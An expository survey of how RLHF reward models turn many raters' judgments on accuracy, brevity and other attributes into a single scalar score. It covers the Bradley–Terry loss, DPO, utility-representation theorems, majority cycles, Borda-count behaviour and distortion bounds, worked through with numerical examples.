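# Eliciting Multi-Attribute Human Preferences Through a Single Scalar Reward Model

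## How do many raters' judgments become one reward score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge an AI system's response and expresses the prediction as one number, the reward. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that get high rewards. The method was first used with simulated robots and Atari games and later with text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the fact that nobody can fully write down what makes an answer good, but most people can recognise a good one.

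Raters, the people who make the comparisons, care about several things at once, such as accuracy, brevity and tone, and they disagree about which matters most. The reward model represents all of this with a single number. Researchers have built alternatives, but *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes one, still describes single-number reward models as the standard in RLHF. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) see a tension between reinforcement learning's origins in problems with one clear goal, such as winning a game, and its use in RLHF to optimize for many people's wishes at once.

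### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, from GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair became one training example, consisting of the prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one they liked less. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. For evaluation, the contractors also marked whether a response made up facts, ignored a constraint in the instruction or gave harmful advice, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. More recent pipelines use the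 same kind of training example, though a prompted language model now often supplies some or all of the labels, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

When several raters have judged the same pair, a developer can pool their judgments by keeping either the majority verdict or the percentage on each side (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). The majority verdict discards more information, since a 70–30 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. OpenAI rarely faced this choice with InstructGPT because, to save money, it had a single contractor label most comparisons. The dataset therefore mostly combined different people's verdicts on different pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

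Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the pooled choices likely. The model itself is usually a language model whose final layer now puts out one number instead of a next word. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, reports a reward model built this way on an open model with 72 billion parameters. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores, through a logistic curve. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

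$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose the first response has reward 2 and the second has reward 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which sums over all recorded pairs, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other:

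$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

In the example, a rater who picks the first response adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks the second adds 1.31, so labels that are less probable under the model add more to the loss and change the scores more. If many raters judge this one pair, their opposing effects on the scores cancel out when the predicted probability of choosing the first response equals the share of raters who chose it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the formula as the binary logit, which economists have long used to infer what consumers value from what they buy.

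The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of those rewards changes no prediction, so the data don't determine a zero point. The InstructGPT team had to choose one, and set the average reward of the answers its contractors wrote to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. A gap of 1 between two responses means that raters choose the higher one at odds of about 2.7 to 1, not that it satisfies them by a fixed amount more.

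In the last step the developer trains the policy, the language model regarded as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The goal is a high average reward without straying far from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood after imitating the written answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is a fallible predictor, least reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

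$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0.5, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by $e^2$, about 7.4.

The procedure worked well as judged by raters, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the pooled judgments of four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group almost as well, with 69.6%. But the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who had passed the same screening, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models would predict the choices of people unlike them.

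### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from the formula for the optimal policy above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

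The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, and differences are all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss in the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

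A response's reward is now implicit in how much more probable training has made it. If $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, the implied rewards predict that raters prefer the first response 80% of the time.

DPO is simpler and needs less compute than the older procedure, and it did at least as well in the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that DPO still assumes one underlying score per response and the same logistic link from scores to choices. It therefore loses the same information about the raters as any other method that relies on a single score.

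### What the raters bring

An attribute is one respect in which a response can be better or worse, such as accuracy or brevity. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives a simple model in which each rater has a private list of weights, one per attribute, and values a response at the weighted sum of its attribute scores. A rater's type is everything private to them that shapes their judgments, mainly their weights and limits.

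Developers influence the weights, and sometimes use more than one set. The InstructGPT team told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, then told the same kind of raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The choice of raters also affects the score. According to Coyne, OpenAI favoured applicants for that project who agreed with the researchers' own rankings, whereas Anthropic in 2022 let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Because of these decisions alone, two companies could apply the same formula to the same responses and get different scores.

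A private constraint is a limit that only the rater knows. It may be a limit on what they will accept. Some people, for example, reject a medical answer that contains a factual error, however clear and friendly it is. It may also be a limit on the time, attention or knowledge they have for the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that shape labels, and notes that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds fatigue over long sessions. OpenAI generally asked its contractors to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, but some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Their comparisons have the same form in the training data as those made by fluent readers.

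The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who made the choice. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix that gives each rater a reliability parameter, which scales the score difference. This distinguishes a careful rater from a careless one, but it still assumes that both are judging by the same reward, so it cannot represent two careful raters who want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the pipeline's assumptions that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. It argues that labels reflect stable preferences to varying degrees, and that the field does not yet have good tools for telling how far a particular label can be trusted.

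### Terms from economics

Economists have studied for decades how to design one rule for many people whose wants they cannot see, and three of their terms are useful here. Private information is what a participant knows and the organiser does not, such as how much an item in an auction is worth to a bidder. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and, where the setting allows them, payments. It is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is in each participant's interest. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the bids are 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder who offered 6 wins and pays 4. If the item is worth 6 to that bidder, a bid of 10 would have changed nothing, while a bid of 3 would have lost an item they could have bought for 4. Bidding truthfully is safe because the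 winner's own bid does not set the price. RLHF also turns reports into an outcome, since it uses raters' labels to produce a trained model, and Rawat argues that feedback should be studied as the product of a mechanism and not as something a developer passively observes. Raters usually receive a wage, but it gives them a reason to report truthfully only if it depends in the right way on what they report.

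### A running example

This example uses one prompt and three answers, each scored from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for brevity. Answer P is accurate but long, with scores (9, 2). Answer Q is short but less accurate, at (5, 8). Answer R lies between them, at (7, 5). The raters fall into three groups. Group A cares mostly about accuracy and group B mostly about brevity. Group C weighs the two equally but rejects any answer with accuracy below 6. The figures under P, Q and R are weighted sums of the scores. For example, group A gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, so its value for P is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

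| Group | Share of raters | Weights (accuracy, brevity) | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.7, 0.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | P, R, Q |
| B | 30% | 0.3, 0.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.6 | Q, R, P |
| C | 30% | 0.5, 0.5; accuracy at least 6 | 5.5 | 6.5, rejected | 6.0 | R, P, Q |

Group C's weights alone would rank Q first, R second and P third, as group B does, but group C ranks Q last because of the limit.

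Suppose every rater judges every pair and always follows their own ranking. Then 60% prefer R to P, 70% prefer R to Q, and 70% prefer P to Q. The pooled data contain only these three percentages. The 70% who chose P over Q include group A, whose members value accuracy highly, and group C, whose members would have chosen Q if not for a limit that nobody asked them about. Both groups gave the same label, which records only that P is better and not the weights or limits behind the choice.

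## Can one number represent a single person's trade-offs between attributes?

Even one rater has to weigh accuracy against brevity and tone, so a single score could fail even when raters don't disagree. Economists and decision analysts had largely answered the question of whether one number per response can represent one person's judgments by 1980.

### When a ranking has a numerical form

A score function represents a rater's preferences if it gives the higher number to whichever of two responses the rater prefers, and equal numbers to responses they like equally. Such a function exists only if the rater's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two responses, the rater either prefers one or likes both equally. Transitive means that a rater who prefers P to R and R to Q also prefers P to Q. (A group's pooled preferences can run in a cycle even if each member's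 do not.) Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with multiple criteria, that these two conditions are enough when the number of options is finite or countably infinite. Written responses meet that requirement because each is a finite string of characters, so one could in principle list them all.

If the options vary continuously, so that accuracy can be any real number between 0 and 10, completeness and transitivity no longer suffice. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that adding continuity is enough. Preferences are continuous if a strict preference still holds after any sufficiently small change to either option.

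These theorems establish only an order. Group A in the running example values P, R and Q at 6.9, 6.4 and 5.9, but 3, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking equally well. RLHF also uses the spacing between the numbers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies P's odds against R by 2.7 under the first set of numbers and by 7.4 under the second. The Bradley–Terry model takes the spacing from choice frequencies, not from strength of preference, the judgment that one improvement is bigger than another. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) reports that some economists distrust such judgments because they correspond to no choice that a person could actually make.

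### When the score is a sum over attributes

A score function can exist without splitting into separate contributions from accuracy, brevity and tone. An additive function does split:

$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n) = v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n).$$

With three or more attributes, the condition for an additive score is mutual preferential independence, which Smith and Dyer take from Debreu and from a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. It requires that the rater's preferences over any subset of the attributes not depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes. Suppose a rater accepts a much longer answer in exchange for one more point of accuracy when the tone is formal, but not when it is chatty. The trade-off between accuracy and brevity then depends on tone, so no sum of attribute scores can represent this rater's preferences, although an unrestricted score function still can. With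 only two attributes, an additive score requires a stronger condition.

The weighted sums in the running example are even more restrictive, because each point of an attribute always counts the same. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a person who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No weighted sum fits both preferences, because the first requires a pair of trousers to have more weight than a jacket, and the second requires it to have less. An additive function can fit both, since it can let the fourth pair of trousers add less than the first. Brevity may well work the same way, with a cut from very long to long mattering more than one from short to very short.

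Even when an additive function exists, asking about one attribute at a time can produce the wrong one. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ranking is additive. If an analyst asks which quality level lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but the halfway point on the logarithmic scale is about 0.45. If the analyst builds a scale for each attribute from such answers and adds the results, the total can rank options in the wrong order. Developers run the same risk when they ask raters to grade each attribute separately and then add the grades.

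### Strict priorities

Some preferences are complete and transitive, but no single numerical score can represent them. Suppose a rater always prefers the more accurate answer and considers brevity only when accuracy is exactly equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by first letter and then by second. They are not continuous, since a tiny drop in accuracy can reverse a preference. If each answer is scored as (accuracy, brevity), the rater prefers (7, 8) to (7, 2) but prefers (7, 2) to (6.999, 8).

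*On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) sets out the proof, which goes back to Debreu. At any accuracy level $a$, the rater prefers $(a, 8)$ to $(a, 2)$, so a score function $u$ must leave an interval between $u(a,2)$ and $u(a,8)$. Intervals for different accuracy levels cannot overlap, because the rater still prefers the long answer at the higher level to the short answer at the lower one. Each interval contains a rational number, and no two intervals share one, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as accuracy levels. But the rational numbers are countable and the accuracy levels, which are the real numbers between 0 and 10, are not, so no such function exists.

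The proof requires the rater to distinguish arbitrarily small differences in the attributes. If both attributes take whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the function 11 × accuracy + brevity reproduces the rater's ranking exactly, since one point of accuracy outweighs all ten points of brevity. With scores to one decimal place, the weight on accuracy must exceed 100, and with two decimal places, 1,000. Human raters do not distinguish accuracy to the thousandth of a point, so a large finite weight would describe them well enough. Banerjee's result also covers milder cases, such as a car buyer who scores cars on a mix of safety and mileage and picks the higher mileage when two cars tie. In that case, the mixed score alone fails to capture only the buyer's preferences between cars that tie exactly.

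### Incomparable answers

Completeness is a more doubtful premise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people sometimes have a preferential gap between two options, where they neither prefer one nor like both equally. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite empirical studies that found people have incomplete preferences.

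A small improvement can show whether two answers are tied or incomparable. Suppose a rater cannot rank P, at (9, 2), against Q, at (5, 8), but clearly prefers P⁺, a slightly shorter version of P at (9, 2.5), to P. If P and Q were tied, the rater would prefer P⁺ to Q, but a rater who finds them incomparable may still be unable to choose. When the task forces this rater to choose and the rater flips a coin, P and P⁺ each win half their comparisons with Q, and the Bradley–Terry model would infer from those results that all three answers are equally good. But the rater picks P⁺ over P every time, so no assignment of one number to each answer fits all three results.

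Such a gap can arise when raters are unsure of their own weights. A rater might be confident only that accuracy deserves a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, a range in which some weights favour P and others favour Q. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) notes that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A standard reward model gives each option a single number, so it cannot show that a rater is unable to compare two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option an interval or a list of values so that a system can recognise hard choices.

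### What a score hides and what a score function reveals

The score of one response does not show which attributes earned it. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity, P, Q and R all score 6.2, though one is accurate and long and another is short and less accurate. It is tempting to conclude that the scoring has lost the rater's trade-offs, but that does not follow. The trade-offs are in the way the score changes from one response to another. For group A, one more point of accuracy adds 0.7 and one more point of brevity adds 0.3, so a point of accuracy is worth about 2.3 points of brevity. In general, for accuracy $a$ and brevity $b$, the rate is

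$$\frac{\partial u/\partial a}{\partial u/\partial b}.$$

Stretching or squeezing the scale of $u$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of each trade-off rate by the same factor, so a score function that captures only the order of a person's preferences still determines these rates.

Recovering them takes well-chosen comparisons. Suppose a rater uses linear weights, $w$ for accuracy and $1-w$ for brevity. P is then worth $2 + 7w$ and Q is worth $8 - 3w$, so a preference for P over Q shows only that $w$ exceeds 0.6. Comparing either answer with R gives the same threshold, because R lies halfway between them. More generally, a rater accepts a loss of $\ell$ points of brevity for a gain of $g$ points of accuracy only if $w$ is greater than $\ell/(g+\ell)$. Someone in group A would choose an answer at (8, 3) over R, which puts $w$ above 0.67, but would choose R over an answer at (8, 2), which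 puts $w$ below 0.75. Further comparisons could make the range as narrow as needed.

The calculation requires attribute scores for each response, which ordinary comparison data do not include. It also assumes the weights are linear. Group C puts a weight of only 0.5 on accuracy but still chooses P over Q because of its unstated limit.

### Is scalar reward enough?

In 2021 a dispute began over whether a single number, or scalar, is an adequate reward for AI systems in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence could arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment, much as a squirrel that seeks only food needs perception, memory and planning to get it. Their hypothesis concerns which abilities emerge, not whether rewards can express everything people want. But in support of it they say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations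 of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that human feedback can supply a reward for goals that people recognise but cannot define. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a scalar reward is the special case, since a list of rewards can have length one. They also argue that some goals, such as lexicographic priorities, cannot be expressed as a scalar, and that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Adding an answer S at (6.5, 5.5) to the running example illustrates the second problem. S beats P only if the weight on accuracy is below about 0.58, and beats Q only if it is above about 0.63, so no weighting ranks S first. Yet a rater who judges each answer by its weaker attribute would rank S first, because its lower score is 5.5, compared with 5 for Q and 2 for P.

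This is a good argument against weighted sums, but reward models are not restricted to them. A neural network that maps text to a number can learn to score each answer by its weaker attribute. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that non-linear scores are possible, and object mainly that they make learning harder in tasks with many steps. The agent may have to wait until the end for any reward, and must keep track of how much of each objective it has achieved so far. In RLHF, the reward model usually scores the finished response anyway.

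In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study when a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can rank all policies the same way as a goal with several objectives. They prove that if the goal depends on the average amount of each objective that a policy achieves, a scalar Markovian reward can do this only when the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot represent strict priorities, maximising the worst objective, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

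The ranking of policies can depend on whether attributes are averaged across answers before they are compared. Suppose a policy gives P 30% of the time and Q 70% of the time. Its average accuracy and average brevity are both 6.2, so if policies are judged by their weaker average, it beats always giving S (5.5) and always giving Q (5). No score for individual answers can produce that ranking, because the average score of a mixture of P and Q never exceeds the better of the two. But a user who asks once gets either a long answer or a less accurate one. If policies are instead judged by the weaker attribute in each answer, the mixture averages only 4.1 and S wins. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the first standard the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. Raters who judge one response at a time are applying the second, which a scalar score can represent.

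A scalar reward cannot represent every goal for a model's overall behaviour. Suppose a developer wants answers as brief as possible, provided that average accuracy is at least 6. Always giving R meets this condition and always giving Q does not, so the developer prefers R. If the model instead gives P half the time and R or Q the other half, the averages become (8, 3.5) with R and (7, 5) with Q. Both mixtures are accurate enough, so the developer now prefers the one with Q because it is briefer. This reversal violates independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one does not change which is preferred. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example, and prove that a Markovian reward can represent a goal if and only if the underlying preferences satisfy independence, completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity and a condition on how preferences treat delay.

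Scores for separate responses also cannot express a preference about how the responses fit together. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) shows that no Markovian reward can express some goals of this kind. For example, a user might accept British or American spelling but want the same one in two separate answers. The second answer should then score higher for British spelling if the first is British, and higher for American spelling if the first is American. A score based only on the second answer cannot do both. Having raters judge whole conversations would solve this.

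Skalse and Abate also show that, under standard conditions, a designer cannot make an agent risk-averse by reshaping its Markovian reward, contrary to what Silver and colleagues suggest. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each end point, but give it little weight because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to use it. Writing a single response has this tree shape, however, because the finished text records every choice that led to it. A reward model can therefore apply any transformation to the score of a finished answer.

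The objection that applies most directly to rating single responses is that nobody can re-weight a scalar score later. Suppose a developer has learned group A's scores and now wants to serve someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.3. An answer that scored 6.4 under the old weights might be R, at (7, 5), or an answer at (6.4, 6.4). Under the new weights these are worth 5.6 and 6.4, but the developer cannot tell from the old score which answer it was. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with a separate reward for each objective can learn in advance how to behave under many weightings, whereas one trained on a scalar has to learn again when the weights change. Separate rewards take more computation, and they require someone to name and measure the attributes beforehand, which plain comparisons do not.

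## What does the fitted score measure when raters disagree?

A single number can represent most of the preferences one person is likely to have. But RLHF pools the choices of many people and uses them to fit one score per response. These scores don't necessarily match any one person's preferences or the group's average.

### A mixed group does not choose like one rater

Under the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add, so odds multiply. If a rater picks answer X over Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y over Z at 3 to 1, the odds of X over Z must be 6 to 1. Pooled choices can break this rule even when every rater obeys it. Suppose half the raters score X, Y and Z at 8, 4 and 0, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The first half picks X over Y 98% of the time and the second half 50%, so the pool picks X over Y 74% of the time, and Y over Z equally often. A single Bradley–Terry rater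 with those two percentages would pick X over Z 89% of the time. The pool does so only 75% of the time, because the indifferent half still picks X only 50% of the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no single Bradley–Terry rater can reproduce every mixture of Bradley–Terry raters.

The running example has the same problem. In it, 60% of raters prefer R to P and 70% prefer P to Q. These are odds of 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, so a single Bradley–Terry rater with those odds would pick R over Q 78% of the time, but only 70% of raters prefer R to Q. If the data compare each pair equally often, the scores that minimise the loss are about 0.99 for R, 0.71 for P and 0 for Q. These scores predict 57% for R over P (actually 60%), 73% for R over Q (actually 70%) and 67% for P over Q (actually 70%). More data would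 not correct these errors.

### Majority cycles

A weaker requirement is that the score be higher for whichever of two responses a majority prefers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a score exists if and only if the group's preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, which is a loop of responses in which a majority prefers each one to the next. In the standard example, three equal groups of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two thirds of raters then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No score can match these preferences, because it would have to put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and numbering its places from the bottom up gives a score.

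How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed. Liu, Long and colleagues show that if at least three raters rank the responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result still holds if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed bounds. Real raters probably agree more than the result assumes, since nearly everyone ranks a helpful answer above gibberish. The result also counts cycles among poor answers, such as three that all lose to a fourth. With three responses, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle.

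In the running example, a majority prefers R to both other answers and P to Q, so a single score can match every majority. But even when such a score exists, training may not find it.

### The fitted score follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a theorem about what a reward model learns when there is hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but that the model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, and a model that can give each response any score.

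Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of choices that favour $a$ over $c$, and let $\hat u(a)$ be the fitted score of $a$. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a small change in $\hat u(a)$ makes no difference to the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the total of the win shares that the model predicts for $a$ against the other responses, and the right side is the actual total. In the running example, the model predicts shares of 57% and 73% for R, and the actual shares are 60% and 70%. Both pairs add up to 130%, so the total is right even though each prediction is wrong.

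Now add one half to both sides, as if $a$ had also faced itself and won half the time. The left side becomes $G(\hat u(a))$, where

$$G(t) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - \hat u(c)\big)$$

and the sum runs over all responses. This function is the same for every response and increases with $t$. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when its win shares have a higher total. Apart from a rescaling, that total is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. If one response wins every comparison, its best score is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds another increasing term, and the argument still works.

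The Borda counts in the running example are 1.3 for R, 1.1 for P and 0.6 for Q, so the reward model ranks R first. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit rewards also follow the Borda count.

The Borda winner can lose to another response in a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, and X has a Borda count of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. But Y gets 0.4 against X and 1.0 against Z, a total of 1.4, so the reward model ranks Y first. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, so a score that agrees with all of them exists. Training doesn't produce that score because Y's unanimous win over Z counts for more than its narrow loss to X.

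### Borda count and average reward

Many researchers would like the score to track the average of what each response is worth to the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the Borda count differs from this average. The count also averages over raters, but it uses only the share of responses that a given response beats in each rater's ranking, not how much better it is. If a rater finds most responses middling, the count gives less weight to the few they love or hate than the average worth would.

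This matters most when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% and each lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including it is worth 1.2 units per customer on average, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. But giving extreme preferences less weight can be useful, since a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

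The Borda count and the average reward rank responses identically, under mild conditions, if each response's value varies around its average in the same way, independently of the others. So the score can be a good guide to the average reward when disagreement resembles random noise, but it is less reliable when groups of people consistently want different things.

In the running example, the average weighted scores are 6.44 for Q, 6.04 for R and 5.64 for P, so Q has the highest average, although it comes last by Borda count. But these averages leave out group C's limit, which did affect the labels. If group C had labelled by its weights alone, Q would have won 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, and the two methods would have agreed. If the averages take the limit into account, and a rejected answer is worth less than about 5.2 to group C, R has the highest average too.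 The comparisons show that group C ranks Q last, but not how bad Q is for them.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which no limit is involved. Three equally large types of user judge summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, users choose the medium summary over the short one 50.3% of the time. Types A and C each choose it with probability 73%, and type B with probability 5%. Medium beats long by the same margin, and short and long tie. The medium summary wins narrowly even though it has the lowest average reward. Type B's preference for short over medium is three times as strong as type A's preference for medium over short, but tripling the strength of a preference raises the choice probability only from 73% to 95%.

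The ranking also depends on which responses the developer compared. In another of their examples, two equally large types of rater give the first response rewards of 6 and 3, the second 1 and 9, and the third 4 and 4. The second has the highest average and narrowly beats the first, but the first wins 57% of its comparisons with the third, while the second wins 52%. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two appear equally often, the second ranks above the first. At 4%, the order reverses. Unlimited data would not prevent this, because the fitted score measures how well a response does against the others in the dataset. Making the raters noisier can also reverse the order, even if their underlying rewards stay the same.

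Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether such reversals occur with real opinions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from very likely (A) to not at all likely (D). The researchers estimated a reward for each option among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked option C first, though it was the second or third choice of each group. The average reward ranked D first. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between options changed the Borda winner.

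They chose that question as an illustration. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them (about 20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough. These percentages may not carry over to RLHF, because people were choosing their own survey answers rather than judging a chatbot's, and the rewards came from a model of how people choose.

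Raters can also disagree because a developer gave them different instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 4% of cases, the helpfulness model in 52%, and the combined model in 25%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model picked the more helpful response 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model. The pooled labels mixed two attributes, and the reward model's input did not indicate which one a given rater had judged.

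### How much average utility can be lost?

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose by using only people's rankings or choices. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 2 means the method may deliver half of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply the concept to RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$. They call $\kappa$ the temperature, although here a higher value means less noise. At temperature 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 with probability 99.3%, and a response worth 0.2 over one worth 0 with probability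 73%.

They prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited users. At temperature 5 this is about 2.53, so even the best method can end up with only about 39% of the achievable average.

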